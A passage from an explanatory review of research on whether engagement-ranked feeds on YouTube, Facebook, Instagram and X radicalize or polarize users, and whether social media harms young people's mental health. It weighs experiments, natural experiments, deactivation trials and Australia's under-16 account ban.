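| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, counterfactual bots | October 2021 to December 2022 | Early 2023 |

None of these studies has data from before 2019 on both what people watched and what YouTube recommended. Ribeiro's team collected comments from the whole period of the complaints, but did not start recording YouTube's recommendations until at least four months after the correction began.

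### The system nobody can run again

The later evidence is fairly strong that, from 2020 on, YouTube's recommender seldom led people to extremist channels unless they already watched such material. This evidence can't establish whether the recommender was harmful from 2012 to 2018, because the numbers in 2020 would be low whether YouTube had repaired a harmful system or the system had never done much harm.

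YouTube's figures suggest that the earlier system did recommend more of this material. If watch time from borderline recommendations fell by 70% during 2019, as the company reported, it was more than three times as high in January as at the end of the year. Applying the same ratio to Chen's strictest measure would raise it from 0.01% of visits to about 0.03%, which is still small. But YouTube's definition of borderline differs from Chen's definition of extremist, and January 2019 may not be a good guide to 2016, when Tufekci watched the Trump rallies.

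Hosseinmardi and colleagues write that to test whether the earlier recommender led viewers to extreme videos, they would have to recreate YouTube as it was then, which is impossible as far as they know. An outsider would need the old model, the videos then on the site and accounts with viewing histories from that time. YouTube could have kept a holdout group on the old ranking for a few months in 2019 and let researchers study it. Quickly correcting the system for everyone was better for viewers, but it removed the best chance of learning what the old ranking had done.

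Some of the old system's effects may also appear in the data as viewers' preferences. Imagine someone whose viewing averaged 0.05 on the partisan scale in 2012. Over six years, recommendations raise the average to 0.25. In 2022, researchers copy this person's history to a new account that follows only recommendations, and its viewing averages 0.12. They subtract 0.25 from 0.12 and report that the recommender makes the person's viewing less partisan by 0.13. That is correct for 2022, but it treats the earlier increase of 0.20, which recommendations caused, as the person's own taste.

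Someone who always had strong partisan tastes, and whom the recommender never influenced, would produce the same result. The same problem affects Chen's strictest definition of a rabbit hole, which excludes people who already subscribed to a similar channel, because a recommendation may have led them to subscribe. Chen and colleagues suggest that susceptible people may have been radicalized before 2019. To determine whether the recommender changed viewers' opinions, researchers would need to know what those viewers thought before it could have influenced them. But the survey that predicted viewing so well in Chen's study dates from 2018, six years after YouTube switched to optimizing for watch time.

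## Does ranking by engagement make people more hostile or polarized?

Researchers can't rerun the old YouTube, but they have studied political hostility by changing some real users' feeds, leaving others unchanged, and surveying both groups afterwards. They usually measure affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing party and its supporters rather than disagreement with them about policy. In the standard survey question, the "feeling thermometer", people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

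Critics of engagement ranking think it shows people more hostile posts than they would otherwise see, and that reading them makes people dislike the other side more. Most experiments test only one of these two claims.

### Which posts engagement ranking selects

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared two versions of the Twitter feed for 806 American users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

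The tweets from the engagement ranking expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more animosity toward a political out-group, by 0.24. They also made people feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. A shift of that size would move someone from the median to about the 43rd percentile.

Users rated the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking slightly higher overall than the newest tweets, but they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so engagement was a particularly poor proxy for what users said they wanted to read about politics.

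Milli and colleagues also tried ranking each person's tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People's feelings about either side afterwards did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement ranking. A variant did better by choosing the less hostile tweet whenever a reader wanted two equally. The test drew on only about twenty tweets per person, though, and a platform could choose from far more.

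The participants reported their feelings immediately after each tweet, and those feelings may have faded within the hour. A longer experiment took place on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, during the 2024 US presidential election. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, researchers assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks: one ranked by engagement, one in chronological order, and one that gave less weight to politically extreme users. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), the engagement ranking amplified toxic and moralized political posts, and the redesigned feed reduced them without spoiling people's experience of the site.

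The Bluesky researchers were mainly interested in what users believe about other people. They argue that a feed full of outrage makes users overestimate how hostile partisans are. Users could make that mistake without becoming more hostile themselves.

### The 2020 election experiments

The best-known experiments on attitudes came from a collaboration between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US election. Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one for about three months. They detected no reduction in affective polarization, though they had predicted one, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US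 Election Research Studies*.

However, the chronological feed changed several things at once. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* reports that people spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. If political and uncivil content both make people more hostile, the increase in political content and the decrease in uncivil content could have cancelled out.

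Another experiment, reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. Reshares had been central to Facebook's 2018 formula. People without reshares saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about the news, but the researchers detected no effect on their political opinions.

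Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether people become polarized because they mostly hear from their own side. The study had 23,377 participants. For three months, the researchers lowered the ranking of content that the treatment group received from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such sources supplied 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. The treatment group also saw less uncivil language, but none of the eight political attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance changed measurably, including affective polarization.

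Part of the reason may be that most of Facebook isn't about politics. For the median user, political posts made up 6.9% of the feed, and a little over half of those came from like-minded sources. Cutting the like-minded political posts by a third would remove about one in every 80 posts in the feed.

Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to the 55th percentile. Germano and colleagues estimated that Facebook's 2018 change had an effect of about that size on hostility in Italy. The Nyhan experiment therefore rules out a large effect from like-minded content, but it could have missed a smaller one.

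Hendrix and Barrett (2024), in *The Politics of Social Media Research*, note that the first results led to headlines suggesting concerns about Facebook were overblown. Even if every experiment was sound, those headlines went too far, because the experiments tested a milder version of the 2018 formula. They began on 24 September 2020, after Facebook had reduced the boost for political posts likely to start long chains of comments and reshares. A week later, the weight on the "angry" reaction was zero. The experiments therefore did not measure how the original formula had affected people's politics.

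### The emergency changes to Facebook's ranking

Facebook also changed the ranking while the experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, meant to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but they had not reported these changes, so readers could not tell that the ranked feed had changed during the study.

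Bagchi and colleagues used separate Meta data on how often people viewed links to more than a thousand news sources. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. The experiment ran until 23 December, so up to 51 of its 91 days fell within that period.

The size of the drop matters because Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which made Facebook's ranking look protective. A rough calculation shows how much of that difference the emergency changes could explain:

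| | Untrustworthy content (chronological feed = 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Chronological feed | 100 |
| Ranked feed, as measured | 59 |
| Ranked feed without a 24% emergency reduction | 59 ÷ 0.76 = 78 |

On these figures, the usual ranking would still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but nearly half of the measured gap would have come from temporary rules. The true share could be smaller, since the rules covered only part of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that they and Guess's team defined untrustworthy content differently, and that a surge of misinformation around the election may have exaggerated the later drop. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

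The criticism weakens the finding about what people saw more than the finding about their attitudes. In another experiment from the same project, researchers cut people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% on both platforms for several months. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports no measurable effects on attitudes. If a 70% cut had no detectable effect on attitudes, a temporary 24% cut probably did not hide a large effect on polarization.

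This defence works only if the emergency rules mattered mainly because they reduced untrustworthy news. They may also have reduced angry arguments or changed which friends' posts people saw. Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with Facebook's ranking during an unusually cautious period. Their result still holds for that comparison, but it is weaker evidence about the ranking people see in an ordinary month.

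### Moving hostile posts up and down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct test, run on X without the company's help. (The journal *Science* published the experiment in 2025.) A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts expressing at least four counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of the average feed.

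The 1,256 participants used X for ten days in the summer of 2024, and for the last seven the researchers changed some people's feeds. In one experiment, they moved hostile posts so far down that people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. Those people became 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party. In a parallel experiment, the researchers added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, raising exposure by 23%, and participants became 2.5 degrees colder. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while reading the calmer feed, and more while reading the hostile one, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

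These results are good evidence that hostile posts make people more hostile, at least for a week. About three quarters of participants did not notice the extension affecting their experience, so few are likely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The size of the effect is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 2.1-degree change runs from 0.15 to 4.06. Adding a few hostile posts also had as large an effect as removing nearly all of them, which is odd, although the confidence intervals are wide enough that the two effects could differ considerably.

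Piccardi and colleagues changed the number of hostile posts directly, so they did not test whether engagement ranking increases that number. They found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. The evidence that engagement ranking favours hostility comes from Milli's audit and the Bluesky experiment.

Together, these findings suggest why the chronological feeds had so little effect. Suppose that removing nearly all hostile posts warms people by two degrees, and that switching to a chronological feed removes a quarter of those posts. If the effect is proportional, the switch would warm people by about half a degree, which an experiment as precise as Piccardi's could not distinguish from zero.

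*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings over a much longer period. It studied 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. Some kept the platforms' own ranking, and the rest had their feeds altered in their browsers by one of the alternatives. Two alternatives favoured posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also lowered the ranking of insults and outrage. A third favoured political posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans, a fourth favoured posts that broke political stereotypes, and the fifth added news from a range of credible outlets.

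On average, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The researchers estimate that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. Adding news reduced the index by 0.044 standard deviations, and favouring constructive posts while demoting outrage reduced it by 0.042. The researchers could not detect a clear effect for any of the other three rankings individually.

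An effect of 0.027 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to the 51st percentile. The 2020 experiment on like-minded content could not have detected an effect that small, so the two results do not conflict. The effect could also be due to chance. The researchers chose ten main outcomes, and if these were independent, testing all ten at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. All five rankings moved the index in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they shared a control group, so their results were not independent. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones, so a platform making the same changes might get a larger effect.

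With the new rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. So X's usual ranking was not maximizing time spent there on desktop computers, at least for these users. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

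### Turning X's ranking on and off

In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed and the ranked For You feed, so researchers could pay people to use one or the other. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed and the rest the ranked one, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the ranking on and turning it off.

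Turning the ranking on moved political opinions in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an overall index. People were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Turning the ranking off had no detectable effect on these opinions. Neither change altered affective polarization.

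Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed more posts by conservatives and political activists, and 58% fewer by news organizations. People new to it began following more accounts of conservative activists, and would still see those accounts if they later returned to a chronological feed. The researchers found that, after the experiment, a chronological feed would have shown 60% more posts by conservative accounts to people who had switched to the ranked feed than to those who had stayed on the chronological one.

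The explanation fits the data, but people had chosen their original feed. Someone who sought out the chronological feed may react differently to a new feed than someone who never changed the default. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they could not rule out differences in personality. They also did not separate the effect of ranking by engagement from the effect of favouring conservatives, and a company could do either without the other.

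| Experiment | Change to the feed | Participants | Length | Effect on hostility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 727 | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts | 529 | 1 week | 2.5 degrees colder toward the other party |
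| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking turned on or off | 4,965 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

### Effects that trials of individuals can miss

All the experiments in the table assigned feeds to individuals, whose friends mostly kept their usual feeds. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that such trials can badly underestimate social media's effect on a society.

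In a Facebook experiment on voting, some American users could tell their friends that they had voted and see how many others had. This led to 60,000 extra votes by the users and another 280,000 through their friends. Counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four fifths of the extra votes.

A simple model shows how much this could matter for hostility. Suppose that a ranking raises each person's hostility by d, and that each unit of added hostility in one person adds k units among that person's friends, who influence their own friends in the same way. If the ranking covers everyone and k is between −1 and 1:

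total effect = d + kd + k²d + … = d ÷ (1 − k)

A trial that changes only a few people's feeds measures roughly d. If d is 0.03 standard deviations, which is too small for the 2020 experiments to detect, the total depends heavily on k:

| k | Total effect on society, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.03 |
| −0.5 | 0.02 |

The votes correspond to a k of about 0.82, but nobody knows the value for hostility. People might copy their friends' anger, or it might put them off, which would make k negative. If d is exactly zero, the total is zero whatever k is. The model leaves out publishers and politicians, though, and a trial of individuals also misses any change in what publishers and politicians post.

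Bak-Coleman and colleagues also doubt that researchers can learn what a platform has done to people by removing part of it. If long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, stopped using it for a week, they would still speak the language about as well, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, people who became hostile over years of using a ranked feed might stay hostile after a few months without it.

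They cite the X experiment, in which turning the ranking on changed opinions but turning it off did not. This supports their argument for opinions about policy and current events, but not for affective polarization, which did not change in either case. Piccardi's results count somewhat against the argument for hostility, because people who saw fewer hostile posts warmed to the other party about as much as those who saw more cooled toward it. Still, people may have more lasting feelings that took years to form, in addition to those that change within a week.

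A trial can also mislead researchers by being too short. A smoker who quits for two weeks becomes irritable and gains weight, so a two-week trial would make smoking look healthy. Some of the companies' own tests of feeds went wrong in this way. Stray's experiment avoids this problem better than the others because some participants used the new rankings for months.

Interference also affects these trials, as it does the companies' A/B tests. Someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the ranked feed and reshared, which makes the two groups more alike.

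Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that individual trials can also overestimate effects, but they expect most errors to make effects look smaller. If they are right, the null results from 2020 are weak evidence that engagement ranking is safe. But those results are not evidence of harm either, because a harmless ranking would also produce null results, and critics could discount them with the same arguments.

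To tell a harmless ranking from one whose effects are mostly collective, researchers could assign rankings to whole groups of connected people, so that most of a participant's friends have the same kind of feed. A large enough trial would be expensive. Platforms have developed such designs for their own A/B tests, but the academics who worked with Meta in 2020 assigned people individually.

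## Do these platforms harm young people's mental health, and why is that still disputed?

Most research on this question compares people who use a platform with people who do not, so it provides only indirect evidence about the effects of ranking. Even if leaving Instagram makes people happier, changing what its feed is optimized for might not.

Few experiments change only the feed and then measure mental health. Stray and colleagues did this when they tested five alternative rankings, and they found no effect on well-being. But they studied Facebook, Reddit and X, while the debate over teenagers is mainly about Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat.

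The dispute began with a decline in young people's mental health. The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018 (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022, *Social Media and Mental Health*). Self-harm and suicide among American teenagers have also risen. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, uses the term "social media hypothesis" for the claim that the spread of social media and smartphones is a major cause of these trends.

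### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then admitted other colleges in stages, checking students' email addresses, until it opened to the general public in September 2006. Braghieri and colleagues used this staggered expansion as a natural experiment. They combined the dates Facebook opened at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey from 2000 to 2008.

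Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time. Suppose depression rises from 25% to 28% of students at colleges that get Facebook between two surveys, and from 25% to 26% at colleges whose access does not change. The first group would probably have had the same 1-point rise without Facebook, so the estimated effect of Facebook is 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points.

Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival on campus worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. They equate this to 2 more students in every 100 with depression, up from a baseline of 25. That is a little over a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The effect grew with longer exposure and was larger among students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. The researchers think these students were more likely to compare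 their own lives unfavourably with what they saw on the site.

The estimate is causal only if students' mental health would have followed similar trends across the colleges without Facebook. More selective colleges got Facebook earlier, and their students already had worse mental health. The researchers controlled for fixed differences between colleges and for steady differences in trend. They could not rule out every sudden change that coincided with Facebook's arrival, but such a change would have had to reach each group of colleges when Facebook did.

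Using stronger assumptions, they calculate that the introduction of Facebook explains about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. That figure is much less certain than the 0.085 estimate, because it applies an effect from the mid-2000s to later years, when students used different apps and devices.

The study is good evidence that a social network can harm its users, but not that engagement ranking does, because Facebook had no news feed during the rollout (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*). The study appeared eighteen years after Facebook opened, although the student survey had been collecting the data it needed all along.

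### Paying people to quit

Two of the leaders of the 2025 study had published a smaller deactivation study in 2020. They randomized 2,897 people, and most of their analysis covered Facebook users who were willing to leave the site for a month for $102. Leaving improved self-reported well-being, especially for people who had felt worse at the start.

The larger experiment, part of Meta's collaboration with academics, took place before the 2020 presidential election. It had about 35,000 participants, some on Facebook and the rest on Instagram. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Because both groups joined a study about quitting, the design reduces the expectations problem that Meta cited when it ended Project Mercury. Participants then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious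 during the past four weeks.

| | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improvement in emotional state, in standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| New position of someone who started at the 50th percentile | 52.4th | 51.6th |
| Size compared with an average psychological treatment | 22% | 15% |
| Share of the freed time that went to other apps | About three quarters | All of it |

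The Facebook result is statistically strong, but the Instagram result did not meet the researchers' threshold after they adjusted for testing 61 outcomes. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, the largest effect for any age and gender group on that platform. But the researchers had not planned that comparison, and on Facebook the benefit was larger for people over 35.

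The last row of the table shows that people who left Instagram spent the time on TikTok, YouTube, web browsers and other apps, not offline. The experiment therefore compares Instagram with its substitutes. If the substitutes are also harmful, the effect of leaving all social media could be larger than 0.041.

The experiment also provides little evidence about children, because every participant was at least 18. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed it. The effects might differ outside an election season, though the researchers found no sign that politically active people benefited more than others.

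### Small effects and doubled risks

The two sides often interpret the same evidence differently. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 32 experiments, Burnell and colleagues found that depression and anxiety fell when people were asked to use social media less. Haidt and Rausch, the best-known proponents of the social media hypothesis, describe the fall as substantial. Felton lists the same analysis among the research that critics cite as evidence that the effects are small.

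Researchers have had similar disagreements over survey data. The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reported in 2019 that the correlations between social media use and mental health were small. They drew partly on Monitoring the Future, a survey of American school students. Felton notes that studies reporting large effects have used the same survey.

An invented example shows how both descriptions can be accurate. Among 1,000 teenagers, 100 are heavy users of social media.

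| | Teenagers | Depressed | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy users | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 90 | 10% |

Heavy users are twice as likely to be depressed. Yet the correlation between heavy use and depression is just under 0.1, so heavy use accounts for less than 1% of the variation in who is depressed. Even if heavy use causes the whole difference in risk, it causes only 10 of the 110 cases of depression. A heavy user's parents might reasonably care most about the doubled risk, while someone trying to explain a national trend would care more about the 10 cases.

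Real studies have found ratios like the one in the example. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour. The ratio for girls was 2.65.

### Haidt and Rausch's case

*The Anxious Generation* (2024), by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, is the book that did most to popularize the social media hypothesis. In After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* (2026), Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch set out seven kinds of evidence for it. The right-hand column lists the most obvious weakness of each.

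| Evidence | Example | Why it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Young people's accounts | Nearly half of young people in a Harris poll wished TikTok, X and Snapchat had never been invented | Users cannot know how they would feel without the apps |
| Parents, teachers and clinicians | 44% of American parents in a 2025 Pew survey named social media as the worst influence on teenagers' mental health | They have heard the same news stories |
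| Company documents | Meta's internal surveys of teenagers | Leakers and lawyers chose which to reveal |
| Surveys at one point in time | The British 14-year-olds | Depression may lead to heavier use |
| Surveys that follow people over time | Heavy use predicted later symptoms among 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 | A third factor, such as bullying at school, may cause both |
| Experiments in using less | The 32 trials in the meta-analysis | Most lasted a week or two, and participants knew they had cut down |
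| Natural experiments | Mental health worsened in parts of Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States as fast internet arrived | Fast internet also brought games, films and much else |

The argument depends on the different kinds of studies having different weaknesses. Depression leading to heavier use could explain the British survey's results, but not those of a randomized experiment. An experiment's results could come from participants' expectations, but these wouldn't explain the increase in hospital diagnoses that some of the internet studies found. If social media were harmless, several unrelated errors would all have to make it look harmful.

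This argument works well for the last four rows but less well for the first three, which all rely partly on what people believe about social media. Felton warns that adding more studies with the same flaw does not fix it. Those three rows are better evidence of particular harms that victims can observe directly, such as sexual extortion or cyberbullying.

Haidt and Rausch also distinguish whether the products are safe for children from whether they have harmed whole populations. A dangerous product with few users would hardly affect national statistics. To answer the second question, they multiply the share of users harmed by the number of users. Nearly all teenagers use the apps, so even a harm that affects a minority of them reaches millions. This estimates how many teenagers were harmed, but it doesn't show how much of the rise in depression social media caused, because some of those teenagers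 would have become depressed anyway.

Newer research tends to support them on the importance of age. In *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026) followed Australians aged 12 to 18 and compared early, middle and late adolescence. In the Royal Children's Hospital's *Why Early Adolescence Matters*, the team concludes that waiting until children are older to give them accounts has value. The study is observational, so it shares the weakness in the fifth row.

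### The sceptics' case

Critics including Przybylski and Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, think the hypothesis goes far beyond the evidence. They argue that if social media were the main cause of such a large decline, quitting would help much more than it does, and heavy users would differ much more from light ones.

In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research on social media and adolescent health. It concluded that the literature did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, according to Techdirt's *Yet Another Massive Study Says There's No Evidence*. Studies that tracked feelings of sadness over time had mostly found little or no effect. Among LGBTQ teenagers, social media use was associated with fewer symptoms of depression but more bullying.

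Techdirt, a technology blog, takes the review as further proof that the idea of inherent harm has been "debunked". The committee was more cautious, and also wrote that the effect of social media on well-being is hard to determine while companies control their data so tightly. Reviewers can fail to find convincing evidence because a harm is small or because nobody has been able to measure it properly.

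Critics also cite an Oxford University study of nearly a million people in 72 countries, which, Techdirt reports, found no evidence that social media led to psychological harm. Averages this broad could hide harm to a smaller group, such as young teenage girls, but they are evidence against the idea that social media makes most people miserable.

Other causes may explain part of the decline. One review attributed it to the loss of opportunities for children to play and explore without adults watching, and Haidt himself gives that an important role. Felton adds economic hardship. A chart starting in 2012 also leaves out earlier changes in teenage suicide rates, which were much higher in the 1990s, then fell, and began rising again around 2008. A cause that arrived in the 2010s cannot explain the 1990s peak, though it could explain some of the later increase.

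Adults have worried about new media before. In 1954 the US Senate held hearings on whether comic books were turning children into delinquents. Video games later caused similar alarm, and South Korea kept its night-time gaming curfew for ten years with little evidence that it worked. This history is a reason to distrust parents' and politicians' impressions, but it can't show what Instagram does to a 13-year-old. The list of past panics is also selective, because people stop calling an alarm a panic once it turns out to be justified, as it did with cigarettes.

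### What quitting trials leave out

Felton examines the sceptics' argument, which rests on the small effects found in experiments. He compares existing trials with hypothetical ones that would test the social media hypothesis more directly, and finds three differences.

Joining social media may do more harm than quitting can undo. To test the effect of joining, researchers would recruit teenagers who had never used social media and have a random half of them start. To test the effect of quitting, they recruit daily users and have half of them stop. Suppose Alice has used social media for two years and has developed a habit of comparing herself with other people. Three weeks without it may do little to break the habit, but Bill, who has never used it, might acquire the same habit in his first three weeks.

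Trials are also much shorter than the exposure that worries people. For a 16-year-old who started at 14, the question is whether two years of use caused harm compared with no use. A typical trial would test only whether stopping for three weeks after those two years is better than continuing. A longer break might help more, or the benefit might fade as the person got used to it, so short trials could either understate or overstate the harm.

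Felton thinks the number of people who quit matters most. In nearly all the published trials, participants leave social media while most of their friends stay. If Alice quits, her friends can still show her posts on their own phones. If social media has made them anxious, their anxiety may affect her. If they make all their plans online, she may miss out. Newspapers may also publish more bad news because it spreads well on social media, and that news would reach her even if all her friends had quit.

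Let Y(a, b) be Alice's score for depression, where a is 1 if she quits and 0 if she does not, and b is 1 if everyone else quits and 0 if nobody else does. Then:

local effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

global effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

The effects for a population are averages of the effects on everyone in it. The following three schools are invented. In school A, friends' posts still reach Alice after she quits the platform. In school B, she is cut off from her friends if she quits while they stay. In school C, other people's use does not affect her.

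| | School A | School B | School C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody quits | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only Alice quits | 9.6 | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| Everyone quits | 7 | 7 | 9.6 |
| Local effect | −0.4 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Global effect | −3 | −3 | −0.4 |

A trial that recruits one student per school measures only the local effect. In school A, it would miss most of the benefit of everyone quitting. In school B, it would find that social media is good for Alice, even though she and her friends would all be better off without it.

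Because the trial gives the same result in schools A and C, a small measured effect cannot refute the hypothesis, but it also gives no reason to think that real teenagers are like those in school A. Felton says he is defending the hypothesis against one criticism, not endorsing it. Even a perfect trial would measure only how social media affects people. Estimating how much of the past decline social media caused would require further assumptions about everything else that changed.

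The college study offers a partial check because Facebook reached whole campuses at once. In September 2005, colleges with access had about 86 accounts for every 100 undergraduates. The study's estimate of 0.085 standard deviations therefore includes effects that pass between friends, yet it is only moderately larger than the 0.060 that Allcott and colleagues found when individuals quit. This is some evidence against a huge gap between local and global effects, at least for early Facebook. But the two studies used different questions, age groups and decades, and students in 2005 did not have Facebook on their phones.

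### Trials of whole schools and towns

Researchers could measure something closer to the global effect by randomly assigning whole schools. All the pupils in some schools would give up social media, or agree not to start, and pupils in the other schools would carry on as usual. If the benefit per pupil were much larger than in individual trials, the sceptics' argument from small effects would be much weaker. If it were about the same, Haidt and Rausch would have to give up the claim that individual trials miss most of the harm.

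Such trials need many schools, because pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of pupils per school, and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. With 200 pupils per school and a ρ of 0.02, the multiplier is about 5. Researchers would need about 3,600 pupils, or 18 schools, in each group to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, and about 110 schools in each group to detect an effect of 0.06.

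Persuading everyone to quit is harder still. Felton cites a trial by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani (2026) that assigned groups of people together and found suggestive evidence of larger effects per person, but only about a third of the other people in each participant's group deactivated their accounts. This appears to be the experiment that Princeton University and the Indonesian research firm SMRC ran between November 2025 and January 2026. *Survey Reveals Impact of Social Media on Mental Health* (Yaputra, 2026) reports that it had 1,502 respondents in 30 provincial capitals. SMRC (2026) concludes that social media harms mental health and that stopping restores it. All the participants were adults, so the result may not apply to schoolchildren.

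A British trial listed in the ISRCTN registry will randomly assign schools to a programme of social media restriction and measure the effects on pupils in years 8 to 10, roughly ages 12 to 15. It received ethical approval in May 2026. A year earlier, the UK government's *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025) was still comparing seven research methods, from reviews of existing studies to randomized trials.

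Restrictions may also have social drawbacks. eMarketer's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* describes mixed results from a UK government trial. A trial that restricted access for whole schools would help show whether the drawbacks come from losing the apps or from being the only one without them.

Assigning whole towns rather than schools would better account for teenagers' friendships across schools, but it would leave fewer, larger groups to compare. Neither design would capture changes in national culture, such as what newspapers print. If the pupils already use social media, researchers would still be studying the effects of quitting, not of never having joined.

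### Australia's age limit

Australia has gone further than any trial by requiring platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, since 10 December 2025, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. As Geraghty and Goldstein (2026) explain in *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*, a 14-year-old can still watch YouTube without an account, but YouTube cannot personalize the feed in the usual way. Researchers could therefore gather some evidence about personalized ranking, as well as about access, by comparing children who stopped watching with those who kept watching without an account.

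The results published so far mostly cover whether children have left the platforms. *Early days, early insights* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, compares surveys taken just before and about three months after the law took effect. Among children aged 10 to 15, the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). But 81.5% had still used one of the platforms in the previous four weeks.

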